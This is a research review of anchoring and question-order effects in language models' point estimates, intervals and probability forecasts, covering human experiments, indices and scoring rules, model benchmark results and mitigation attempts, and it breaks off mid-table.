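# Anchoring and question order in language models' estimates, intervals and probabilities

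## Estimates, intervals and anchors: the terms and how they are measured

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical judgement to shift towards a number considered beforehand. People who are first asked whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles tend to give a higher estimate of its length than people who are first asked whether it is longer than 70 miles. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often show the same pattern. Forecasters, researchers and companies now ask these models for estimates, ranges and probabilities, so it matters how much the answers depend on how the questions are asked. The terms used to study this come partly from the psychology of judgement and partly from statistics.

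The test set in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) includes the question of how many fjords there are in Norway. A model asked only this might answer 1,200 (the answers here are imaginary). If it is first asked whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500, it might then answer 1,600, although the comparison contained no fact about Norway. If it is instead asked for a range that contains the true number with 90% probability, it might answer 1,100 to 1,300. Across a hundred questions of this kind, such ranges may contain the true number sixty times rather than ninety.

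The single best guess is a point estimate, and the range is an interval. The 2,500 is an anchor, a number that is seen before an estimate and may pull the estimate towards itself. The elicitation protocol is the full way of asking, including the wording and order of the questions, the response format, the number of calls and the rule that turns a reply into a number.

### The experiments with people

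The best-known demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), used a wheel of fortune. The experimenters spun the wheel in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from the number. The group that started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that started from 65 gave a median of 45. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

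In a companion experiment, nobody supplied an anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman explained that both groups multiplied the first few terms and then extrapolated too little from the result. That partial result is a self-generated anchor, the nearest human parallel to the first guess a model writes before building a range around it.

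*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) introduced a common scale for comparing questions on different subjects, such as rivers and births, which medians from a single item can't provide. A calibration group estimated each quantity without seeing an anchor, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers became the low and high anchors. This made the anchors equally extreme relative to human guesses, whatever the unit. Other participants judged whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor and then gave an estimate. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that reruns classic experiments on AI agents, reports that the original study had 53 Berkeley students in the calibration group and 103 in the anchored group, with 15 quantities to estimate.

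One of the 15 was the length of the Mississippi. Without an anchor, the median answer was 800 miles, according to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* reports a median of 300 miles after an anchor of 70 miles, and 1,500 after an anchor of 2,000. Across the whole study, the average anchoring effect was 0.49 on a scale where 0 means that the anchor had no effect and 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Yasseri and Reher (2019) cite that figure in *Fooling with facts*, and found 0.61 in their own experiment with 549 players of a prediction game. The two figures are only partly comparable, because the players' anchors were mostly true facts that a sensible forecaster would use, such as the longest or shortest recent time for the flight whose duration they had to predict.

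Anchoring's effect on factual estimates is among the best established in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), repeated four of the 1995 items in 36 samples and found a significant shift in the expected direction for every item in every sample. They changed the procedure slightly by giving participants the anchor as information and omitting the higher-or-lower question.

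The evidence for anchoring on plainly random numbers is weaker. The LessWrong post gathers attempts to repeat a 2003 study in which the prices people offered for goods followed the last digits of their social security numbers. One attempt succeeded and another gave mixed results, but two in which the experimenters rolled dice in front of the participants found no effect. These studies asked for prices rather than estimates of facts, and some asked people to sell where the original had asked them to buy, so the wheel of fortune result may still hold. But the human figure of about 0.5 comes from comparisons with a number that could have been the answer, so it is a poor benchmark for a model's response to a number from a slot machine.

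Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, noted that researchers use "anchoring" for a procedure, a result and a mental process. Here it means the result, which is that estimates end up closer to the anchor than they otherwise would. This definition leaves open whether a model gets there by anything like human adjustment. Chapman and Johnson preferred uninformative anchors in experiments because people may assume that a number was mentioned for a reason, and using it is then an ordinary inference about the speaker rather than an error. A model that learned from human conversation may be making the same inference.

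### How a model comes to write a number

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens before it. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. For a prompt x and a reply of n tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

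P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Anything to the right of the vertical bar can change what comes next. In the fjord prompt, the 2,500 is there from the start, and the model's own "1,200" is added once the model has written it. If the reply must give a best guess and then a range, the model conditions both bounds on the guess, and if the range comes first, it conditions the guess on the bounds. A reasoning model also conditions its answer on the working it writes out beforehand.

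A perfectly coherent forecaster would give the same three numbers whether the guess or the range came first, because one can split a joint probability into conditional steps in any order. The procedure doesn't guarantee this for a trained model. The two orders produce different texts, and the model may continue them differently.

Conditioning makes it possible for a stray number to influence an answer, but training may have left a model almost insensitive to such numbers, so experiments have to establish the size of the effect case by case. The software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt yields different numbers on different runs. Huang and colleagues therefore put each of their higher-or-lower questions to almost every model 100 times with the high anchor and 100 times with the low one. Conditioning is also why it matters whether related questions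 go into separate calls or a joint one, since in separate calls one answer never enters the text from which the model produces the next.

### The anchoring index

The scale from 0 to 1 is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

With anchors of 20 and 80 and median estimates of 30 and 54, the index is 24/60 = 0.4, meaning the estimates moved four tenths as far as the anchors. A negative value means the estimates moved in the opposite direction from the anchors. The index is 20/55, or 0.36, for the wheel of fortune medians and 1,200/1,930, or 0.62, for the Mississippi medians.

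If there is an unanchored control group, the pull of each anchor can be computed separately. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* divides the distance from the control median to the anchored median by the distance from the control median to the anchor. For the Mississippi, the ratio is 500/730 = 0.68 for the low anchor and 700/1,200 = 0.58 for the high one.

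Plain differences serve badly when a quantity could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Suppose the anchors are 10 and 10,000 and the estimates 100 and 1,000. The answer has changed tenfold, yet the index is 900/9,990, about 0.09, because the high anchor swamps everything else. Taking logarithms first turns differences into ratios:

log index = ln(high estimate / low estimate) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

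The log index gives one third for the same case. Anchors of 66.7 and 150, which are 100 divided and multiplied by 1.5, with estimates of 90 and 120, give 0.288/0.811, or about 0.35. The plain index there is 0.36, so the choice of index hardly matters when the anchors are close together. It matters more for the Mississippi, where the log index is 0.48 and the plain index is 0.62. The foodborne disease paper objects that logarithms alter the original data and distort the result. This objection has some force for percentages, where a step from 1 to 2 is seldom as important as one from 40 to 80, but little for populations or prices, where errors are naturally a matter of ratios. The log index requires positive numbers, and its values are not comparable with those of the plain index.

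A high index does not prove a fault. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and of 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. For an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, so returning it is arguably reasonable. The index measures how far estimates move, and judging whether they should have moved that far requires knowing how strong the anchor was as evidence.

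The results also depend on how the measures are calculated. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index on each question, because some models moved away from the anchor on a few items. As a result, chance differences in either direction count as pull toward the anchor, and a model that ignores anchors completely will still average somewhat above zero. For irrelevant numbers, such as a slot machine that stops on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight, they instead measure the average relative change between answers with and without the number. This measure ignores direction, so ordinary variation between runs raises it too.

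Psychologists often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the spread of individual answers. In the replication by Klein and colleagues, the four items gave values of d from 1.17 to 2.42, against 0.93 for the 1995 study as a whole, although the LessWrong post found that the estimates had moved less than in 1995 on every item. This may be because the answers were less spread out, or because the 1995 figure was computed differently. Small spreads are a bigger problem with language models, because when a model gives nearly the same number on every run, a trivial shift can produce a very large d and easily pass a significance test. Huang and colleagues guard against this by counting a higher-or-lower question as anchored only if the difference is statistically significant and the index also exceeds 0.4.

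Even with the formula fixed, an index applies only to a model tested under a particular protocol. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) crossed nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 ways of running what a reader might take for one test, each with its own index.

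### Scoring intervals and probabilities

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports 63% coverage for 90% intervals from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Intervals that are too narrow for their stated probability show overprecision, a fault that people share. The paper calls this overconfidence, but that word also covers a model that claims to be 95% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time. A model can have either fault without the other.

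Coverage is easy to game. A model could give absurdly wide ranges for nine questions in ten and a useless sliver for the tenth, and its coverage would be a perfect 90%. The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, closes this loophole by charging for width as well as for misses:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the true value to the nearest bound

Here α is the probability of a miss implied by the stated level, 0.1 for a 90% interval, and the distance is zero when the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better. If the true value is 26, a 90% interval from 10 to 20 has width 10 and misses by 6, so it scores 10 + 20 × 6 = 130. An interval from 5 to 30 contains the true value, so its score is just its width, 25.

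The factor of 20 comes from the stated level of 90%. Raising the upper bound by one unit adds 1 to the score for width and, if the truth lies above the new bound, cuts the penalty by 20. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance on each side, which makes it an honest central 90% interval. At the 99% level the factor rises to 200, and a few large misses can dominate an average. The score is also in the unit of the question, so averaging it over miles and births is meaningless without a common scale. Epstein and colleagues avoid this by asking for every answer as a power of ten.

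The usual measure for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

### Three faults that are easy to confuse

A shifted estimate, an interval that is too narrow and an answer that changes with order can each make a model's number untrustworthy, but any one of them can occur without the others. One model might have an anchoring index of 0.4 but give ranges wide enough to contain the truth nine times in ten, and produce the same estimate and range whichever it writes first. Another might be unaffected by anchors and order, with estimates too high as often as too low, but give ranges of plus or minus 5% around estimates that are typically 20% off. A third might give a recession a 30% chance when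 that question opens the conversation and 40% when it follows a question about interest rates, though neither prompt contains an outside number or asks for an interval.

Researchers measure anchoring by changing the anchor while keeping the question order fixed, and order effects by rearranging the same questions. Neither test needs the correct answer, so researchers can run both today on forecasts about 2030, but they can measure coverage only once the correct answers are known. Fixing one problem also doesn't fix the others. Widening an interval can restore its coverage but leaves its centre where the anchor moved it. Asking each question in a separate call stops one answer from affecting another but doesn't correct an interval that was already too narrow.

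However, the faults can share a cause. In the recession example, the model had already written a figure for interest rates before answering the second question, and that figure may have acted as a self-generated anchor. An experimenter can test this by keeping the question order and replacing the model's first answer with a higher or lower one. If the recession forecast rises or falls with the substituted number, the order effect is at least partly anchoring. If the forecast stays at 40% regardless, the subject of the earlier question is the more likely cause.

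## How far an irrelevant number moves a point estimate

Since 2023, experimenters have measured anchoring indices in language models from slightly below 0 to about 1, on a scale where people average around 0.5. On factual questions, small models' estimates tend to shift more than large models' estimates. Strong models from late 2026 hardly shift on facts they know, but fairly recent models still shift when a question has no right answer to recall, such as what share of a budget to spend on advertising.

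### Tests from 2023 and 2024

In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) found no anchoring in an early test of text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The model could already answer the classic questions, such as how many countries there are in Africa, so they used a quantity it could only estimate, the length of a string of 40 to 60 random punctuation marks.

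The prompt was a fragment of computer code. In the simplest version, one line set a variable to the anchor, and the next left the length of the string for the model to fill in. The anchor was either small (10 to 29) or large (71 to 90). A second version had two such variables. In the other two, the anchors were the stated lengths of one or two other strings, so they were the same kind of quantity as the estimate. Each version ran 840 times, half with small anchors and half with large ones.

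With a single variable, the mean estimate was 41.5 after small anchors and 41.3 after large ones, a gap that chance easily explains. In the other three versions, estimates were lower after large anchors. The difference was clearest with one other string, where the mean was 45.8 after small anchors and 42.0 after large ones. That gap is too regular to be chance, but it is much smaller than the distance of 61 between the midpoints of the two anchor ranges, so the index is about −0.06.

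Shaki and colleagues could not reproduce the anchoring that Jones and Steinhardt had reported in GPT-3 a year earlier. This may have more to do with the prompt than with GPT-3. The model never had to compare the string with the anchor, and in ordinary code the value of a variable does not affect the length of an unrelated string on the next line.

In a study first published in December 2024, Lou and Sun found plenty of anchoring in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models' answers shifted with the hints they were given, which Huang and colleagues describe as facts and expert opinions. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so a sensible reader would also give it some weight. The study's more useful finding is that the usual prompting remedies failed.

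Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Each anchoring item gave the model the role of a manager with something to allocate, such as a budget for promoting a telecommunications company's new service on social media. The model picked one of 11 options from 0% to 100%. The control version presented only this choice, while the treatment version first posed a question such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" Each model received 1,000 such pairs, five for each of 200 scenarios.

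The average anchoring score was 0.39, the fifth highest of the 30 biases tested. Individual models ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku, and a baseline that chose options at random scored 0.00. Larger models were no less susceptible to anchoring. GPT-4o scored 0.60, GPT-4o mini 0.40 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.35.

Malberg and colleagues calculate these scores by taking the difference between the control and treatment answers and scaling it by the larger of the two measured values. The scores are therefore not anchoring indices, and 0.39 does not mean a slightly milder effect than the human 0.49. The anchor may also have been relevant, since asking "more than 87%?" could suggest that large figures are under discussion.

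### SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, the test set with the fjord question, to measure anchoring across many questions. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate candidate questions modeled on a few human examples. Annotators then removed unsuitable questions, looked up the true values and checked that the models could not already supply them.

The finished set has 60 "semantic" and 40 "numerical" questions. In the semantic questions, the model first says whether the quantity is higher or lower than a number of the same kind, then gives its estimate. These questions cover ten topics and include both facts and everyday decisions. In the numerical questions, an unrelated number precedes the question, as with the slot machine and the pelican, and the model never compares it with the quantity.

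Huang and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 15% of answers before computing anything, and they capped the index and the relative change at 1. They counted a numerical question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the average change exceeded 20%.

| Model | Index, semantic questions | Semantic questions anchored | Relative change, numerical questions | Numerical questions anchored |
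|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% |
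| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% |

The semantic index falls as the models get stronger. It averages 0.56 for the two tiny models, 0.49 for the next five, 0.41 for the GPT-4o pair and 0.30 for the two reasoning models. Huang and colleagues take the human range to be 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models are anchored at least as strongly as people. That reading is generous, because only six of the eleven models reach 0.4 and only two exceed 0.6. The small models look roughly human, and the strongest look somewhat less anchored than people. The two reasoning models are also very large and probably know more than the others, so we can't tell from the table how much of their advantage comes from reasoning.

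Unrelated numbers anchored a smaller share of questions in every model except the two tiny ones and Falcon3-7B. For Qwen3-235B, 5% of the numerical questions is only two out of 40. Even the larger figures are hard to interpret, because one prompt had an extra sentence and the other didn't. A remark about a slot machine might change a small model's answer regardless of the number. A better control would keep the sentence and leave out the number.

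Huang and colleagues also looked for the anchor's influence inside Llama-3.1-8B, using ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. They used activation patching, in which experimenters run the model once normally and once with a corrupted input. They then repeat the corrupted run, but restore one token's internal state at one layer from the normal run. If this brings back much of the original answer, that token mattered at that layer.

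In the semantic questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the earlier of the model's 32 layers, and no more than the words naming the thing to estimate. The model's own reply to the comparison, "Higher" or "Lower", hardly mattered. If that holds more widely, anchors shift estimates because the model reads the number, not because it has already answered "Higher" or "Lower". This evidence comes from ten questions and one model of modest size, so it is worth following up but doesn't establish how language models behave in general.

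### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Most of these studies sample a model's answers repeatedly and compare the averages. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) instead measured how anchors changed the probabilities that six open models gave to candidate answers, which removes sampling noise. It also used alternative questions and anchor pairs, which reduced the risk that the models were recalling famous examples they had memorised. The probabilities mostly shifted towards the anchor, with large differences between models.

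In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, five models answered a pricing scenario 20 times under each of two anchoring conditions. The anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same figure on every run, whichever anchor they saw, but this is weak evidence that they resist anchoring, because twenty identical replies to one scenario carry little more information than a single reply. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate with one another, told the sellers to use anchoring, and found that models responded to it much as people do. However, a buyer can learn something about the seller from the opening price, so some response to it is sound bargaining.

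Psychologists once had legal professionals throw dice before proposing a criminal sentence, and found that the total affected the sentence although it was irrelevant to the case. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapts this experiment for Jev, an AI decision model. The prompt stated that two dice had been tossed, gave their sum, and then described a shoplifting case that was identical every time. Jev's mean sentence changed with the sum. It otherwise resisted being misled, choosing correctly in all 500 responses to each of nine questions with a tempting wrong answer.

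The evidence on Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a side result in *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether a model's values affect its answers. The model estimated quantities in a "donation bet", where an answer on one side of a threshold was the good outcome. When answers below the threshold were good, Opus 4.8 usually gave much higher answers if the threshold was at the 80th percentile than if it was at the 20th, even at a high reasoning setting. *Value Leakage* describes this as strong anchoring. Some of the gap may come from the bet itself, because a model that favours the good outcome has to lower its answer much further to get below the 20th percentile than the 80th.

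Kraishan (2026), *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on the budget-style questions of Malberg and colleagues. It covered six biases with five items each and ran every prompt ten times per setting. Anchoring was the only bias that went in the human direction. On four of the other five, including framing and loss aversion, all seven models leaned the opposite way, so anchoring doesn't seem to be part of a general tendency to copy human errors. The anchoring effect was large relative to its variation between items (d = 1.89), but five items are a weak basis for estimating its size.

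Two further studies from 2026 examine where the number comes from. AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests them across several ways of introducing the number into the prompt. Experiment A in Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) kept the number fixed and changed only its stated source. Jhang calls AnchorBench the work most relevant to that experiment.

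Experiment A used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. In one pair of prompts, the anchors were presented as output from an unrelated random-number generator, and the model had to say whether the true value was higher or lower. In another pair, the same numbers were presented as coming from a "reliable reference source". A fifth prompt had no anchor. Each of the five prompts had two versions, one asking for a single number and the other for five estimates with weights, which Jhang averaged. Each prompt was run in a new conversation.

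Qwen3-8B, a small open model running without a thinking phase, had a mean log index of 0.946 for the supposedly random numbers when it gave a single answer. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so the model's estimate was about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one. The model was more or less repeating the number in its prompt. With five weighted estimates, the index fell to 0.338, which means the estimate was still about 30% higher after the high anchor.

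On gpt-oss-120b, the change of format had the opposite effect, raising the index from 0.039 to 0.197, or the gap from about 3% to about 17%. Jhang did not test what caused the rise, but a model that can answer correctly with one number must produce four more when asked for five estimates, and the anchor may influence those. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both had small mean indices when they gave a single answer.

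All of these averages are descriptive. On 22 October 2026, before the main data collection, Jhang published a plan that included two tests relevant to random anchors. The first was whether the index for a single answer was above zero, and the second was whether the five-estimate format changed it. Jhang ran both tests for Sonnet 5.5 and only the first for gpt-oss-120b, and none of the three results showed a reliable effect. Jhang reported results for GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash without formal tests, because a trial round showed that the models could give too many of the true values. Qwen3-8B was only a descriptive benchmark.

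The most striking results therefore have no preregistered test behind them. This hardly matters for Qwen3-8B's average of 0.946, which chance would not produce over some 50 questions. The rise on gpt-oss-120b is less certain. A null result on 50 questions also does not show that the effect is zero.

### Prompts meant to weaken the anchor

Telling a model to ignore the number does little to reduce anchoring. In Lou and Sun's experiments, as Jhang summarises them, the stronger GPT models stayed anchored despite this instruction, and also when prompted to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) or to reflect on their answers. When *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* named the anchoring experiment in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b followed the anchor on invented quantities slightly more closely than before.

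Lou and Sun had more success with hints from several sides, such as a high and a low figure together. The two figures pull the estimate in opposite directions, so it should land between them. This helps most when the truth also lies between them, which is hard to arrange without knowing the answer.

Huang and colleagues compared a wider set of remedies on two small models. The table gives the index on the semantic questions and the share of all questions, semantic and numerical, that they counted as anchored.

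| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B: index | Llama-3.1-8B: anchored | Qwen2.5-7B: index | Qwen2.5-7B: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 34.7% | 0.463 | 40.0% |
| "Think carefully" instruction | 0.368 | 36.8% | 0.470 | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge in the prompt | 0.410 | 50.5% | 0.418 | 40.0% |
| Second turn to improve the answer | 0.368 | 38.4% | 0.557 | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored answers | 0.394 | 33.3% | 0.464 | 37.0% |
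| DoLa decoding, low layers | 0.369 | 37.5% | 0.420 | 40.0% |
| DoLa decoding, high layers | 0.377 | 38.5% | 0.393 | 38.0% |
| Set a standard first, then answer | 0.305 | 24.7% | 0.344 | 40.8% |

DoLa decoding picks tokens by contrasting the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. Most of the differences in the table are a few questions out of a hundred, and several are for the worse. The second turn made Qwen2.5-7B clearly worse. Background knowledge more than doubled the share of numerical questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was anchored, from 29% to 62%, perhaps because a small model handles the extra material poorly.

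The procedure in the last row, in which the model worked out a standard for judging the question before answering it, did best. The share of semantic questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was anchored fell from 38% to 19%. For Qwen2.5-7B that share also fell, from 43% to 35%, but the share of numerical questions rose from 35% to 50%, which cancelled the gain. The procedure is worth trying when the anchor is a rival figure for the same quantity, but it has no clear benefit against irrelevant numbers.

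It is harder to say whether reasoning itself reduces anchoring, because the evidence compares different models or different questions. The reasoning models had the lowest indices on SynAnchors, and Jhang reports that Takenami and colleagues also saw less anchoring in reasoning models. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where its answer was not anchored, and they suggest that other considerations gradually dilute the number's influence.

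Kraishan compared each reasoning model to a closely related model, or to itself with thinking switched off. Reasoning did not reduce bias in any of the four model families. Across all six biases, the reasoning versions' bias scores were 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference small enough to be chance. Raising the limit on thinking tokens made no reliable difference either, but the models used few of the extra tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 thinking tokens with a limit of 8,192, and GPT-5.1 stayed at 116 to 118 at every limit above zero. The experiment therefore can't show what effect ten times as much actual thinking would have.

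Both sets of results may be right. Extra thinking can help a model recall or work out a fact, and the anchor then has less effect on its estimate. Kraishan's budget questions have no factual answer to find, so extra thinking can't help in this way.

A simple instruction worked better in the same experiment. When the prompt told the models to restate every number in it before answering, anchoring fell on all five items. The p-value was .057, just above the usual .05 threshold. With only five items, chance alone would move all of them in the same direction about one time in sixteen. The result also seems at odds with the finding that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor more when it was anchored. Repeating a number on request may differ from bringing it up while working towards an answer, but no experiment has separated the two.

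### Why the results differ

GPT-4o was less anchored than GPT-4o mini on SynAnchors, with an index of 0.34 against 0.48. It was more anchored on the management questions of Malberg and colleagues, the other of the two largest tests, with 0.60 against 0.40. The most likely reason is that greater knowledge reduces anchoring when a question has a factual answer, and there is no fact about how much a fictional company should spend on social media. The effect of knowledge also explains why Jhang had to drop the formal tests for the models that knew the answers. But not knowing the answer isn't enough to produce anchoring, because GPT-3 could only guess at the length of its strings and still did not follow the anchor.

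The anchor also has to look like a possible answer. A slot machine that stops on 114 does not give a plausible weight for a pelican, and the larger models tested on SynAnchors mostly ignored such numbers. Jhang's numbers were also presented as random, but each was within a factor of 1.5 of the correct answer, and the model had to compare it with the quantity in question. Qwen3-8B's estimates moved almost all the way to these anchors. Jhang had actually computed each number from the correct answer, so a model that returned the anchor was never off by more than half. The index for these numbers may therefore overstate how far a truly random number would move the same model.

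The results for OpenAI's models can't be read as a trend across generations, because each comes from a different set of questions. GPT-3 showed no anchoring, GPT-4o showed 0.34 on SynAnchors, GPT-4.5 showed 0.06 on a price, and GPT-6.1 Sol showed very little on facts. GPT-5.1 was among the models that still followed anchors on budget questions. An improvement on factual questions is still believable, because SynAnchors shows less anchoring in the strongest models than in the weakest on the same test. There is no comparable evidence of improvement on questions of judgement.

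Some of the disagreement comes from how the index is calculated. The rules for SynAnchors drop the sign of the index, so the reversed result in GPT-3 would have entered the average as a pull of 0.06 towards the anchor. For gpt-oss-120b, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports a median index of exactly 0 on general knowledge, while Jhang reports a mean of 0.039. If the model ignored the anchor on 48 questions out of 50 and copied it on the other two, the median would be 0 and the mean 0.04.

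## When an anchor takes hold, and how it acts inside the network

An anchor's effect on gpt-oss-120b's answer depends almost entirely on whether the model learned the fact in training. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, anchors typically did not change its answers about familiar facts, but its answers about invented quantities more or less repeated the anchor. Other experiments from 2026 suggest that anchors shift smaller models' answers less when the models' confidence is higher, whether or not those answers are correct. Researchers have also begun to trace the anchor's influence through the connections inside the network.

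### Familiar facts and invented quantities

The gpt-oss-120b experiment had twelve versions. The questions were about either general knowledge or invented commodities. The prompt either announced a study of anchoring bias or presented a routine estimation task, and the model had an agreeable persona, a sceptical one or none. Each version yielded 150 to 160 usable answers.

The median index was 0.000 in all six versions with familiar facts. With invented quantities, it was 0.90 to 0.96 when the prompt did not mention anchoring and 0.98 to 1.01 when it did.

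The label matters because a model's training data probably includes descriptions of the classic experiments, so the model could be reproducing the expected result. gpt-oss-120b seems to do something like this in another part of the same benchmark, where several scripted participants agree on an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never gave their answer in the unlabelled version, but it did so in 83% of trials when the prompt described the task as a replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Anchoring, by contrast, occurred even without such a label.

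For about 3 to 4% of the invented items, the anchor was implausibly small and the model gave an estimate many orders of magnitude above it. So even when a quantity is invented, the model can infer a rough size from the wording and the unit.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* also argues that the model lacks the middle range in which people partly know an answer and partly follow the anchor. The experiment, which used one model, can't establish this because its questions were either well known or made up, with none of middling difficulty.

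### When following the anchor is reasonable

If someone asks whether a sack of an imaginary grain costs more than 400 credits, "about 400" is a fair answer. A simple model of a rational reader shows how far an estimate should move:

estimate = (1 − w) × own guess + w × anchor

w = s² / (s² + a²)

Here s is the reader's uncertainty about their own guess, and a is the anchor's typical error as a clue to the true value. Both are standard deviations. The formula assumes that the errors are bell-shaped and independent. Raising the anchor by one unit raises the estimate by w, so w is also the anchoring index.

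For a reader who knows the fact, s and the index are both almost zero, while a reader who knows nothing has a very large s and an index close to 1. Both of gpt-oss-120b's results are therefore consistent with a sensible reader treating the anchor as a reasonably good clue.

To tell bias from inference, an experimenter has to control how good a clue the anchor is. If the prompt labels the number as randomly generated, a is infinite and the index should be 0, however little the reader knows. By that standard, Qwen3-8B's index of 0.946 on such numbers is bias, unless there was reason to doubt the label. Jhang found that labelling the same numbers as random rather than reliable made no uniform difference across models. An experimenter can also use a number that plainly belongs to something else, such as a slot machine's display, so that the test doesn't depend on whether the model treats a claim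 about the source as true.

Stating a prior in the prompt would allow a finer test. For example, the prompt could give a grain's average price as 100 credits, with a standard deviation of 20, and the typical error of a merchant's price report as 20. The right index would then be 400/800, or 0.5. If the merchant's typical error were 40, the right index would fall to 400/2,000, or 0.2, so a model that moved halfway to the report in both cases would overreact in the second. This test would also cover the middle range that the gpt-oss-120b experiment left out.

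### Certainty and accuracy

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) studied what predicts a model's response to plainly irrelevant numbers. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 50 factual questions from a public collection of human anchoring studies. For example, they told the model that the machine had stopped on either 64 or 79, then asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The control prompt had only the question.

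The researchers computed the probability each model assigned to nine fixed answers, rather than letting it write freely, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. For the question about Gandhi, the answers ran from 64 to 79. A model's certainty was the highest of the nine probabilities in the control prompt. Its accuracy was the relative distance between its probability-weighted average answer and the true value. The anchor's effect was the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moved from some answers to others.

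Across six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the effect was smaller when certainty was greater, with about 0.04 less probability moved for each standard deviation of certainty. Once the analysis included certainty, accuracy did not reliably predict the effect (p = .48). The result held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, accuracy was still significantly associated with the effect after accounting for certainty.

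A confidently wrong model shifts as little as a confidently right one. In an example with made-up figures, two models choose among the answers 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The first gives each answer a probability of 20%. The second gives 90% to 65, which may be right or wrong, and 2.5% to each of the others. If an anchor of 80 triples the odds of answering 80 in both models, the probability of that answer rises from 20% to about 43% in the first model, but only from 2.5% to about 7% in the second.

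| | Flat distribution | Peaked distribution |
|---|---|---|
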